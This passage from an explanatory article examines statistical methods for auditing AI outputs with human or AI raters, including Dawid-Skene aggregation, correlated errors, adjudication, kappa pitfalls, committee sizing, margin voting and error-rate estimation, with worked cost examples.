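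3. Re-estimate the labels with these accuracies. On answer 10, A's flag counts for odds of 9, while the passes from B and C count for 4 × 4 = 16. The chance that A is right is 9/(9 + 16), or 36%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each label by its probability. B and C now lose some credit for answer 10, because there is a 36% chance that they got it wrong. Their estimated accuracy falls to 76%, and the chance that A is right rises to 45%.

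In the next two rounds, that chance rises to 49% and then 52%, so the verdict on answer 10 changes from pass to flag. The chance eventually settles at 72%, with A's accuracy estimated at 95% and B's and C's at 72% each. A's estimate is higher because A agrees with each of the others on seven answers, while B and C agree with each other on only six. This pattern fits one good auditor and two weaker ones, although ten answers would be far too few to rely on in practice.

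The full method also estimates the base rate, π, and gives each auditor *j* a separate detection rate *d*ⱼ and false-alarm rate *f*ⱼ. Step 3 becomes

P(bad | votes) = π*D* / [π*D* + (1 − π)*F*]

where *D* multiplies together *d*ⱼ for every auditor who flagged the answer and 1 − *d*ⱼ for every auditor who passed it, and *F* does the same with *f*ⱼ and 1 − *f*ⱼ. Step 2 divides the expected number of bad answers that auditor *j* flagged by the expected number that the auditor saw, which gives the new *d*ⱼ, and does likewise with good answers for *f*ⱼ. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when annotators seem to have different systematic biases.

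How much it helps to weight votes by accuracy depends on the auditors. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) simulated twelve annotators: five experts, five mediocre ones and two who were usually wrong. With three to seven votes per item, Dawid and Skene's method recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels than a majority vote did. The gain fell to 3.0 to 3.5 points without the two bad annotators, and was 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, as cautious auditors do. A simpler scheme, which raised an annotator's weight slightly after each agreement with the consensus, was barely better than a majority vote because experts and mediocre annotators alike reached the maximum weight.

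These simulated votes were independent, as the method assumes. Results on real data are weaker. *Truth Inference at Scale* (Li, 2019) found that crowdsourced datasets often have at least five votes per item from mostly good workers. Under those conditions, a majority vote did very well and most of the more elaborate methods did worse. An organisation with a few careful auditors may gain little from the elaborate methods, while one that hires strangers online, some of whom click at random, could gain a lot.

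### When the estimates go wrong

Auditors who have cast only a few votes are hard to assess. In the running example, someone who judges 100 answers sees only about ten wrong ones. Even if the organisation knew which ten were wrong, its estimate of an 80% detection rate would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Dawid and Skene's method also has to infer which answers were wrong, which makes its estimate less certain.

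The repeated steps can also settle on a poor solution. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the quality of the final estimates is hard to guarantee in general. For example, the votes in the table above would fit equally well if every label were reversed and all three auditors were usually wrong. Starting from the majority vote normally avoids this, but it doesn't protect against it when most auditors miss most errors.

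A wrong model can do as much damage as too little data. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes workers who are experts on only one of two kinds of item. The method gives these specialists most of the weight even on the other kind, where a majority vote would have done better. An audit that mixes medical and legal answers could have the same problem. Estimating accuracy separately for each subject would avoid it, but each estimate would be based on fewer votes.

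Shared errors are worse, because the method assumes that auditors make mistakes independently. Suppose B and C rely on the same outdated website, and A checks properly. B and C agree on all ten answers, and A disagrees with them on the three that the website gets wrong. The method will estimate that B and C are 100% accurate and A is 70% accurate.

Researchers have mainly studied this problem with AI judges. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used Dawid and Skene's method to estimate an upper limit on how often two models would agree on something false, but some pairs exceeded that estimate. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) construct a case with three judges in which assuming independence almost certainly leads to the wrong label, even though each judge's error rates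 are known exactly. They also prove that in some settings where every judge is better than chance, a rule that assumes independence gets a constant share of labels wrong however many judges vote, while a rule that models the links between judges gets almost none wrong.

Their solution estimates how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together and discounts agreement that the pair would show anyway. It beat the older methods on three real tasks. *JABER* (2026), a quality-control method for labels from people and AI, allows for two explanations of any agreement, that the label is correct and that the judges share a bias, and updates both as new judgments come in. Still, votes alone can hardly reveal a mistake that everyone makes, so the organisation needs some answers that it has checked another way.

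### Adjudication and discussion

An organisation can pay for another review of the disputed answers instead of using a more complex formula to combine votes. Two auditors who are each 80% accurate disagree on 32% of answers. Sending only those answers to a third, equally accurate auditor gives the same verdicts as a majority vote of three on every answer, with 89.6% accuracy, because a third vote can't change the verdict when the first two agree. In the running example, this costs $46,400 instead of $60,000 for three full reviews.

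If the adjudicator is an expert who is right on 95% of the disputed answers, overall accuracy rises to 94.4%, slightly more than five ordinary auditors achieve for $10 an answer. This costs less than using five auditors as long as the expert charges less than $18.75 per disputed answer. The accuracy estimate is probably too high, because disputed answers tend to be harder than average and the expert may not reach 95% on them. Adjudication also can't correct the 4% of answers on which both auditors make the same mistake, and that share is larger if their errors are correlated.

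In a German study, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians judge the answers that five AI models gave to medical exam questions. For 3,600 of the questions, two physicians judged each answer, and the tenth physician adjudicated when they did not reach a majority. This settled 2,537 of 2,770 open cases, or 91.6%. A third vote breaks almost any tie between two people unless the third person abstains, so this figure does not measure how often the tenth physician was right. The extra votes also created 120 new ties, because the tenth physician re-judged all five answers to a question when only one was in dispute.

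Some experimental evidence supports discussion. *Cicero* (2018) tested it with crowdworkers who had to decide which relationship between two things a sentence expressed. Workers who discussed their reasons over several turns improved their individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for workers who saw a single round of argument. These workers could support their arguments by pointing to words in the sentence, so the gain may be smaller when the evidence isn't in the text being audited.

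Disagreement also shrinks when people simply see one another's scores. The three experts in the collection of summaries that Narayanan studied rated everything twice, and the second time they could see their colleagues' first scores. Narayanan reports that their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, rose from 0.41 to 0.71. They may have noticed errors they had missed, or they may have moved towards the group to avoid standing out, and alpha would rise in either case.

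In breast screening, where the outcome is later known, many programmes hold a consensus meeting when two radiologists disagree. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, reviewed two years of these meetings at one unit. Recalling every woman whom either radiologist wanted to recall would have meant 815 recalls, while requiring both to agree on recall would have meant none. The meetings recalled 312 of the women, and 40 cancers were found among them.

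Some of the 503 women who were not recalled may also have had cancer. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites two studies in which women whose cases were dismissed at a meeting were more likely to develop cancer before their next screening than women whom both radiologists had cleared. An overruled flag is therefore still informative, so an organisation that audits AI outputs could keep a list of answers whose flags were overruled and recheck a sample of them.

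*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* looked at 167 datasets used to test AI on eye images. Some teams took a majority vote, some discussed the image, some passed it round until everyone agreed and some asked a senior clinician. The evidence doesn't show which method is best, because few studies compare discussion with spending the same money on more votes without discussion. Discussion makes most sense when auditors can show each other evidence, and more votes are probably a better use of the money when they can only report an impression.

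### High agreement, lower kappa

An organisation has to measure how much auditors disagree before deciding what to do about it, and kappa can be a misleading measure. In the German study, the physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and on 82.9% of the answers from the larger Gemma 3 27B. Yet kappa was lower for the small model, at 0.618 compared with 0.656.

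The cause is the base rate again. Only 13.6% of the small model's answers were correct, so the physicians would often have agreed by chance. They disagreed on fewer of the small model's answers than the large model's (10.9% against 17.1%), but chance alone would also have produced less disagreement about the small model. The published averages imply chance disagreement rates of about 29% for the small model and 50% for the large one.

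The gap can be much wider when errors are rare. If 1% of answers are wrong and two auditors are each right 95% of the time, they will agree on 90.5% of the answers but have a kappa of only 0.14. The low kappa reflects a real problem, though it doesn't mean the auditors are careless. Most of their flags are false alarms, so when one auditor flags an answer, the other flags it only 19% of the time.

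Philipp and colleagues also report a version of kappa that replaces chance agreement with a fixed 50%. It equals twice the raw agreement minus 1, which gives 0.78 for the small model and 0.66 for the large one. This restores the expected order but brings back the weakness of raw agreement, because the two people in the first section who flagged 1% of answers at random would score 0.96. Publishing the raw agreement and the share of outputs flagged alongside kappa is safer, because readers can then see which of them accounts for the result.

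### Is disagreement noise or information?

Everything above assumes that each output is either good or bad and that a split vote means somebody is wrong. Many researchers take this view. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) lists disagreement among the errors that better specifications should prevent, and traces it mainly to ambiguity and subjective interpretation. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) argues that once the rules clearly define how to classify each kind of text, most of the remaining errors should be random.

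The best argument for treating disagreement as noise is that an audit applies a standard, which the organisation is responsible for setting. If one auditor counts rude jokes as "harmful" and another does not, they are applying different standards, and a vote won't show which one the organisation intended. The organisation should decide and write the rule down. Averaging the votes is then the right way to handle the remaining mistakes. The organisation also has to either publish an answer or withhold it, even when auditors are split.

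On the other view, a split vote can accurately describe how people see something. The strongest evidence is that splits are predictable. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained AI models on language puzzles that 100 people had each answered. Some models learned only the majority answer, some learned the majority answer with the same amount of uncertainty added on every puzzle, and some learned the actual split of opinion. On new puzzles, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.64 for models trained on the actual splits and at most 0.49 for the rest.

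If disagreement came from mistakes spread evenly over the puzzles, the uniform blur should have done about as well. The result also held when Kohli compared the models with 20 people whose answers had not been used in training. But the result doesn't prove that both camps are right, because a puzzle that is merely hard would also split people predictably. Recording a split accurately also takes more ratings per item than finding the majority verdict.

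*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that people with relevant experience of, say, hate speech are often scarce on crowdwork platforms, so a majority vote will overrule them. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) adds that the group a statement targets is often in the minority among those who rate it. Dawid and Skene's method could make this worse. If only one auditor in five recognises and flags a coded insult, the method will count her flag as a false alarm and give her vote less weight on the next answer.

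The two views suit different kinds of question. Some questions have one right answer, such as whether a chatbot gave the correct date for an election, but others may not, such as whether a joke is offensive. If it is unclear which kind auditors are answering, the organisation could give them some of the same outputs again a few weeks later. Disagreements caused by slips will mostly disappear. Those that come back could reflect either a real difference of opinion or a vague rule, and clearer instructions should remove only the ones caused by a vague rule. Keeping the individual votes costs almost nothing and lets the organisation interpret the disagreement either way later.

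### Two reliable panels that disagree

Committee members can agree and still be measuring the wrong thing. In the standard terms, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) uses, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure.

Narayanan's expert and crowdworker panels, described in the previous section, show that two panels can each produce reliable average ratings yet support different conclusions about an AI judge. For coherence, the reliability of the average rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, where 1 is perfect. But the AI judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' and only 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. A company that hired only one panel would have either considered the judge fairly good or rejected it, depending on which panel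 it hired.

Narayanan tested six versions of the same model as the judge, the largest with 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. Agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while agreement with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. Sixteen AI systems had each summarised the same 100 news articles. Differences between the systems explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on the article, so they seem to have been partly rating the story rather than the summary.

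Narayanan could not identify why the panels differed. Both had the same instructions, but only the experts saw one another's scores and rated a second time, so the difference may come from the procedure as much as from the people. The result therefore doesn't show that crowdworkers are poor auditors in general. Neither weighting the votes nor adding crowdworkers would have helped, because both panels' averages were already stable. Before it pays for a full audit, a company comparing AI systems could run Narayanan's check on a pilot batch to see whether the auditors' scores differ between systems at all.

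The wording of the question can also change between studies. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how later researchers used this collection to test AI judges. The original raters were told to score fluency from 1 to 5 by considering whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. One team gave its AI judge no definition of fluency, and others used scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. When a judge and a panel disagree under these conditions, it may be partly because they were asked different questions.

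## How many auditors, and of what kind, should judge one output?

An organisation that wants to judge every output correctly pays for each verdict in two ways: in fees to the auditors, and in the harm that wrong verdicts do. Extra auditors raise the first cost and lower the second. If a judgment costs *c* and a wrong verdict costs *L*, the best committee size is the odd number *n* that minimises

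*nc* + *L* × [1 − P(*n*, *p*)]

where P(*n*, *p*) is the accuracy of the majority from Condorcet's theorem. Here is the sum for independent 80% auditors at $2 a judgment, when a wrong verdict costs $100.

| Auditors | Fees | Expected loss from wrong verdicts | Total per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $20.00 | $22.00 |
| 3 | $6 | $10.40 | $16.40 |
| 5 | $10 | $5.79 | $15.79 |
| 7 | $14 | $3.33 | $17.33 |
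| 9 | $18 | $1.96 | $19.96 |

Five auditors have the lowest total cost, counting both fees and expected loss, but three cost only 61 cents more, so a rough estimate of the loss is usually enough. Each extra pair costs $4 and is worth hiring if it prevents more than $4 of expected loss. One auditor is best when a wrong verdict costs less than about $42, three up to $87, five up to $163, seven up to $291 and nine up to $505.

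The best size also depends on how good the auditors are.

| Auditor accuracy | Best size, $100 loss | Total per output | Best size, $1,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | $41.20 | 51 |
| 70% | 5 | $26.31 | 23 |
| 80% | 5 | $15.79 | 13 |
| 90% | 3 | $8.80 | 7 |
| 99% | 1 | $3.00 | 3 |

At a $100 loss, the best committees are small for both excellent and weak auditors. Excellent auditors hardly need a second opinion, and weak ones add too little to cover their fees. At a $1,000 loss, hiring dozens of weak auditors becomes worthwhile, at least in theory. The best committee is smaller when auditors share mistakes. If a tenth of the answers are hard in the way described earlier, three auditors with 80% accuracy cost less in total than five ($18.93 versus $20.53).

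For organisations that can't put a price on a wrong verdict, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, set a limit on the error rate and look for the smallest committee with an odd number of members that stays within it. If each auditor is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a 5% limit requires seven auditors and a 1% limit requires thirteen.

### When it is cheaper not to audit

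The first table leaves out the option of not auditing. In the running example, only 10% of the answers are wrong, so publishing them all unread loses an average of $10 per answer, which is less than any committee in the table costs. With a majority vote of auditors who are each 80% accurate, auditing saves money only if a wrong verdict costs more than about $210. The five-person committee at $15.79 makes sense for outputs that are as likely to be bad as good, such as a batch that a filter has marked as suspicious, because publishing all of those would lose $50 per output.

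The calculation also changes if the two kinds of mistake cost different amounts. Suppose a missed error costs $100 but a false alarm costs only the $10 it takes to investigate. In the running example, one auditor is then the best choice, at a total cost of $5.80 per answer, compared with $7.98 for three auditors and still $10 for not auditing.

### One long look or three short ones?

The $6 that pays for three auditors could also pay one auditor to work three times as long. Arrhenius and Markström compare these options in a simple model where a person starts at 50% accuracy and improves steadily with time. If one person reaches 80% in the full time, three people who each get a third of that time reach only 60%, and their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. To match the single auditor, the three would have to learn more than twice as fast, perhaps by dividing up the research and sharing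 what they find.

One long look is better if auditors' accuracy improves steadily with time, but Arrhenius and Markström call such improvement unrealistically efficient in most situations. If auditors reach 80% accuracy within two minutes and only 85% after seven, three short looks are better, together reaching 89.6%. An organisation could find out which case applies by timing auditors on questions with known answers. The long look seems better for a chatbot's answer with six citations to check.

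### One expert or nine cheap raters?

A majority of nine independent raters who are each right 75% of the time is right 95.1% of the time. At $1 each, the nine raters cost $9. An expert who is right 95% of the time and charges $20 costs more than twice as much.

This result depends heavily on the raters' errors being independent. Suppose the raters are right 80% of the time on most outputs but only 30% of the time on a hard tenth, so their average accuracy is still 75%. Nine raters together are then right 89.2% of the time, and adding more cannot raise that above about 90%. The expert costs $11 more per output but gives almost six fewer wrong verdicts per hundred outputs, so the expert is the better buy whenever a wrong verdict costs more than about $190.

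Specialised content can also reverse the comparison. Raters who cannot tell whether a cancer treatment is appropriate are guessing, and taking the majority vote of nine such raters doesn't fix this. But *Metric Match* (2026) reports that labelling by expert oncologists costs up to $500 an hour, or up to $20 for the 2 minutes and 24 seconds that $2 buys in the running example. If the case takes an hour to review, the expert costs up to $500, and the cost rule has to be recalculated with that price.

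Cheap raters can also cost more than they appear to. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowdworkers together labelled an example for about £0.41, including platform fees. But *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports a study that had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers, many of whom had been inattentive. All 41 still had to be paid, so the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33, compared with $68.75 for local students. If the same share of the $1 raters were unusable, nine usable votes would cost $20.50, slightly more than the expert.

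### Crowdworkers, trained coders and specialists

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared 165 American crowdworkers with 13 AI models and three trained coders, who were the researchers themselves, all doctoral students trained in political science. All three groups followed the same written rules to answer yes-or-no questions about texts from 14 published studies, such as whether a speech treats climate change as a security threat. Each crowdworker judged 20 texts from one study, half of them texts on which the AI models mostly agreed and half texts on which the models disagreed most.

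Agreement with the coders was low for both crowdworkers and AI models, but lower for crowdworkers. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.20 between one crowdworker and one coder, and 0.33 between one AI model and one coder. The models were closer to the coders than the crowdworkers were in 11 of the 14 studies.

The researchers also asked five specialists with doctorates to judge the texts from two of the studies. The table shows how often the specialists agreed with each group. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time.

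| Specialists' agreement with | Texts on which AI models agreed | Texts that divided AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Each other | 93% | 60% |
| The three coders | 90% | 56% |
| Crowdworkers | 68% | 66% |

On the easy texts, a coder could substitute for a specialist almost as well as another specialist could, but a crowdworker was a much worse substitute. On the contested texts, specialists barely agreed even with each other, so hiring one would have provided only an opinion, not a settled answer. There were only a few dozen texts, so the small differences in the right-hand column are unreliable.

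In such cases, an organisation may do better to spend money on clearer instructions, which it pays for once, than on extra auditors, whom it pays for every output. For one of the 14 studies, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules with sharper definitions and guidance on mixed cases. Alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 among the three coders and from 0.05 to 0.36 among crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' agreement with the coders rose less, from 60% to 66%, and with only 20 texts, that increase could be due to chance.

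Improving the crowd by choosing its members would be harder. Education, political knowledge and news reading did not reliably predict which crowdworkers would agree with the coders, once the researchers accounted for differences between the tasks.

The comparison has two weaknesses as a guide to hiring. It doesn't measure accuracy, because the coders' answers can't be assumed correct. It also scores crowdworkers individually, although each task had 10 to 13 of them and their combined verdict might have been much closer to the coders'. The low alpha is good evidence that one crowdworker's vote was worth less than one coder's, but it doesn't show how many crowdworkers would have been needed to match one coder.

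*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives a more encouraging example. Its crowdworkers took a 50-item qualification test before labelling German TikTok material for hate speech. A domain expert then labelled 120 of the same items without seeing their answers. The expert's average kappa with individual crowdworkers was 0.65, while the crowdworkers' average kappa with one another was 0.47. Two people who make separate mistakes agree less with each other than either does with someone who makes few, so this is the pattern to expect if the crowdworkers' mistakes were largely independent, the kind a majority vote can remove.

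### Stopping when one verdict is far enough ahead

Assigning the same number of auditors to every output wastes money on easy outputs. If the first three members of a five-person committee agree, the other two cannot change the verdict. An organisation can instead collect votes one at a time and stop when one verdict leads by a fixed margin.

Suppose the required lead is two votes and each auditor is right 80% of the time. The first two votes are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. In the other 32% of cases they split, and voting continues from a tie. The final verdict is therefore right with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94.1%. Each pair of votes has a 68% chance of producing a verdict, so the average number of votes is 2/0.68, or about 2.9. A fixed committee of five is right 94.2% of the time.

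In the running example, that is $59,000 instead of $100,000 for almost the same accuracy. But part of the saving would be possible without the new rule. A committee of five that stops as soon as one side has three votes needs 3.6 votes on average, which would cost about $73,000.

Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of δ-margin Majority Voting for Quality Assurance*, give the general formulas, which come from an old problem about a gambler who plays until he has either won or lost a fixed sum. If φ = *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds that one vote is right and *k* is the required lead, then

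accuracy = φᵏ / (1 + φᵏ)

average votes = *k* × (φ + 1)/(φ − 1) × (φᵏ − 1)/(φᵏ + 1)

For 80% auditors, φ is 4. The last column adds the expected loss when a wrong verdict costs $100, as in the first table.

| Required lead | Correct verdicts | Average votes | Fees | Total per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 1.0 | $2.00 | $22.00 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 2.9 | $5.88 | $11.76 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 4.8 | $9.69 | $11.23 |
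| 4 | 99.6% | 6.6 | $13.23 | $13.62 |

Stopping when one verdict leads by three votes is the cheapest option, at $11.23 compared with $15.79 for the best fixed committee. It is also more accurate than having all nine auditors vote every time.

This rule, which Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis call margin voting, is a special case of a test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. Wald's sequential test adds up the evidence after every observation and stops when the odds favor one answer strongly enough. When all auditors are equally accurate, each vote multiplies or divides the odds by φ, so a lead of two always gives odds of φ², or 16 to 1 for 80% auditors. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

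Wald's version also shows how to use the base rate. In the running example, the odds that an answer is good start at 9 to 1. One pass raises them to 36 to 1, which is enough to publish the answer. Reaching similar confidence that an answer is bad takes a lead of four flags (256 to 9, or about 28 to 1). With these stopping points, the first auditor settles 74% of the answers alone, each answer needs 1.9 votes on average, and about 97.2% of the verdicts are right. If a wrong verdict costs $100, the total is $6.63 per answer, so an audit is now cheaper than publishing everything unread. But a single pass is enough to let an error through, so the audit misses a quarter of the wrong answers. An organisation that fears misses more than false alarms should require more passes to publish and fewer flags to reject. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis give the opposite case of a bank that dismisses an alert on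 a lead of one but needs a lead of three to flag an account for money laundering.

### What can go wrong with a required lead

Auditors must not see the running score, because a vote that copies earlier ones adds no evidence. Collecting votes one by one is slow, so the organisation can request together the smallest number that could decide the result. If the required lead is three votes, it requests three at the start.

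Hard outputs are a more serious problem because they use the most votes and benefit least. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis simulated margin voting with real votes on 108 bird photographs, each labelled by 39 crowdworkers. For about a third of the photographs, most workers chose the wrong label. On one photograph that only 36% of them labelled correctly, stopping the vote at a lead of two gave the right verdict 24% of the time. Requiring a lead of six took almost 20 votes on average and gave the right verdict 3% of the time.

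Over the whole collection, margin voting that stopped once one answer led by two votes was right 70.8% of the time and took an average of 3.4 votes. A committee of five that stopped once its majority was certain was equally accurate and took 3.9. Margin voting therefore saved only 12% of the votes, compared with the 19% given by the formula for auditors who are right 80% of the time.

A long vote is a sign that the output is hard. If all outputs were equally difficult, a score of 5–3 would be as trustworthy as 2–0, since both are two-vote leads. In the bird data, 84% of verdicts were right after 2–0, compared with about 80% after 4–2 or 5–3. So it makes sense to set a maximum number of votes and send any unresolved outputs to an expert, or leave them undecided.

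*Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) describes a large project that added annotators only when the first ones disagreed. Three people first labelled each of 104,450 images. If fewer than 70% of them gave the same answer, the project added more people, up to nine, and accepted 60% agreement for the last two places. It settled 94,954 images and marked the other 9,496 as unresolved. Annotators completed about 4.2 assignments per image, less than half the maximum of nine. However, a percentage is a less consistent standard than a lead. Three votes out of four and six out of eight are both 75%, but the second is much stronger evidence when equally accurate auditors choose between two answers, because the lead is four votes rather than two.

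When auditors vote until one answer leads by a set number of votes, shared mistakes lower accuracy and also make the auditors agree sooner. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis simulated auditors who were each right 75% of the time and stopped at a lead of three, which should give 96.4% accuracy if they voted independently. Accuracy fell to 94.3% when each vote had a 10% chance of copying the previous one, and to 88.4% when that chance was 30%. At 30%, the auditors also needed fewer votes than the formula predicted, so their verdicts would have looked quick and confident to the organisation despite being less accurate.

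### Junior or senior investigators

A stopping rule also changes the comparison between cheap and expensive auditors. With a required lead of three, the 75% raters at $1 each are right 96.4% of the time and cost $5.57 on average, instead of $9 for a fixed nine. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis show that, at equal final accuracy, the value of a vote is proportional to

(2*p* − 1) × ln [*p*/(1 − *p*)]

By this formula, a vote from a 95% expert is worth 4.8 votes from 75% raters, and a vote from an 80% auditor is worth about ten from 60% auditors. These ratios ignore that leads have to be whole numbers. They also assume that auditors make mistakes independently, which probably undervalues the expert.

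They applied the method to 1,000 money-laundering alerts at a bank, where junior investigators were right 74.7% of the time and senior ones 84.0%. The target was 98% accuracy. The table gives costs in units of one junior judgment, so a senior judgment costs 1.5.

| Investigators | Required lead | Correct verdicts | Average votes | Cost per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 3 | 96.3% | 5.62 | 5.62 |
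| Junior | 4 | 98.7% | 7.89 | 7.89 |
| Senior | 2 | 96.5% | 2.74 | 4.10 |
| Senior | 3 | 99.3% | 4.35 | 6.53 |

To reach 98% accuracy, juniors need a lead of four votes and seniors need a lead of three, and the seniors cost 17% less. Seniors would remain cheaper until each of their judgments cost about 1.8 times as much as a junior's. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis suggest that juniors with a lead of three would be the cheapest option if the bank could accept 96.3% accuracy, but by their own figures, seniors with a lead of two are slightly more accurate and cost 27% less.

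The calculation treats all alerts as equally difficult and all votes as independent, so the bank would probably not get 99.3% in practice. If only seniors can judge the hard alerts, the case for seniors is stronger than it appears from the table. It might be better still to have juniors judge every alert first and seniors judge those on which the juniors split.

### Skipping judgments that the majority would overrule

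A stopping rule depends only on the votes so far, but Liao and colleagues also consider who would vote next. They call a judgment that differs from the final majority a minority report, and try to predict and cancel these judgments before anyone does the work.

Removing votes can raise accuracy if a program predicts well enough which votes will be wrong. Suppose auditors are wrong 20% of the time, and the program cancels half of the wrong votes in advance but also 10% of the right ones. It then cancels 18% of all votes, and about 12% of the remaining votes are wrong. If it cancels too many, the committee becomes so small that the gain disappears.

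To test the idea, Liao and colleagues used 1,035,840 judgments that 94 annotators had made over six days on a professional platform. The annotators answered simple questions about objects in street photographs, such as whether something was a person, and took 0.9 seconds on average. Each question received between five and twelve answers. Only 4.2% of the judgments were minority reports. Differences between images predicted them best, followed by differences between annotators.

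The researchers then replayed the records as if the platform had been using their method:

1. For the first 36 hours, the program cancelled nothing and learned which annotators and images produced disagreement.
2. After that, it considered cancelling a judgment only if it had data on both the annotator and the question, and the question already had at least three votes with less than 20% dissent.
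3. It cancelled the judgment if the predicted risk of a minority report was above a chosen limit.
4. It updated its predictions every hour.

At the most aggressive setting, the program cancelled 35% of the judgments and saved about 92 hours of work. More than 99.9% of the majority verdicts stayed the same. Measured against the old verdicts, the new ones had an F1 score of 0.997, where F1 combines missed positives and false positives and is 1 when there are none. Cancelling the same number of judgments at random always did worse. Updating the predictions once a day instead of once an hour limited the saving to about 13%.

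The saving is impressive, but the questions were easy, and the platform had collected more than five answers to each. Stopping once one answer led by a set number of votes might have done about as well. If every judgment had the same 95.8% chance of matching the majority, reaching a lead of three would take 3.3 votes on average instead of 5.3, a saving of 38%. Liao and colleagues compared their method with random cancellation rather than with a stopping rule, so it isn't clear how much the predictions add.

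The cuts also affected annotators unevenly. At the 35% setting, nine of the 87 annotators lost more than half of their work after the first 36 hours, while 19 lost none. People who depend on the income might leave the platform, which the simulation could not capture.

More importantly, the 99.9% measures agreement with the full majority vote, not with the truth. If the majority was wrong about a photograph, reaching the same wrong verdict for less money counted as a success. Like Dawid and Skene's method, this one also works against the few auditors who catch an error that most overlook, because it learns to cancel their judgments. This risk is small for street photographs. An organisation that uses the method should still collect a random sample of the judgments it would have cancelled, and have an expert check the outputs where those judgments differ from the verdict.

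## Should a budget buy more auditors per output or more outputs?

A committee of five makes sense when an organisation needs the right verdict on a particular output. But many audits are meant to measure the whole stream of outputs, such as how often the AI is wrong, which of two models is better, or how far people disagree about its answers. For these purposes, paying a second auditor to judge the same output uses up money that could have paid for a judgment on a new one.

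### Estimating an error rate

Suppose an auditor who never makes mistakes judges a random sample of *n* outputs from an AI whose true error rate is π. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the sample's error rate and the true one, is

√[π(1 − π) / *n*]

For 200 outputs from an AI that is right 90% of the time, the standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. The estimate will be within 4.2 points of the truth 19 times in 20. Halving the standard error takes four times as many outputs. The total number of outputs the AI produces hardly matters, since a sample of 200 is almost as informative about a million outputs as about 10,000.

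Real auditors also add the bias described in the first section, which no sample size removes. The correction for it is known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from one equation. If *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of outputs that auditors flag is

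*s* = *d*π + *f*(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (*s* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

which turns the 26% flag rate in the running example back into 10%.

The correction removes the bias but reduces precision, because dividing by *d* − *f* also magnifies the random error. The standard error becomes √[*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*] / (*d* − *f*), or 5.2 points for 200 outputs. The company would need almost 1,200 outputs to match the precision the perfect auditor achieved with 200.

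A committee has a larger *d* − *f* than one auditor but reads fewer outputs for the same money. The table shows three ways to spend $2,000 on 1,000 judgments, assuming that auditors make mistakes independently and the company knows their rates.

| Judgments per output | Outputs | Share flagged | Standard error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 26.0% | 2.3 points |
| 3 | 333 | 18.3% | 2.7 points |
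| 5 | 200 | 14.6% | 2.8 points |

One judgment per output gives the most precise corrected estimate. Committees come closer to the truth only if nobody corrects the figure.

Rating more outputs once each also works best when raters score on a scale. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a statistical model in which each score is the AI's true quality plus the difficulty of the item plus the rater's random error. Rating the same item again averages out only the rater's error, while rating a new item averages out both. Suppose difficulty and rater error each have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale. Then rating 300 outputs once each estimates the average quality with a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with 2.3 points for rating 100 outputs three times each.

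### When the auditors' rates are uncertain

Estimating the auditors' two rates from gold questions adds uncertainty. If there are *m* bad and *r* good outputs among these questions, the variance of the corrected estimate (the square of its standard error) grows by

[*d*(1 − *d*)π² / *m* + *f*(1 − *f*)(1 − π)² / *r*] / (*d* − *f*)²

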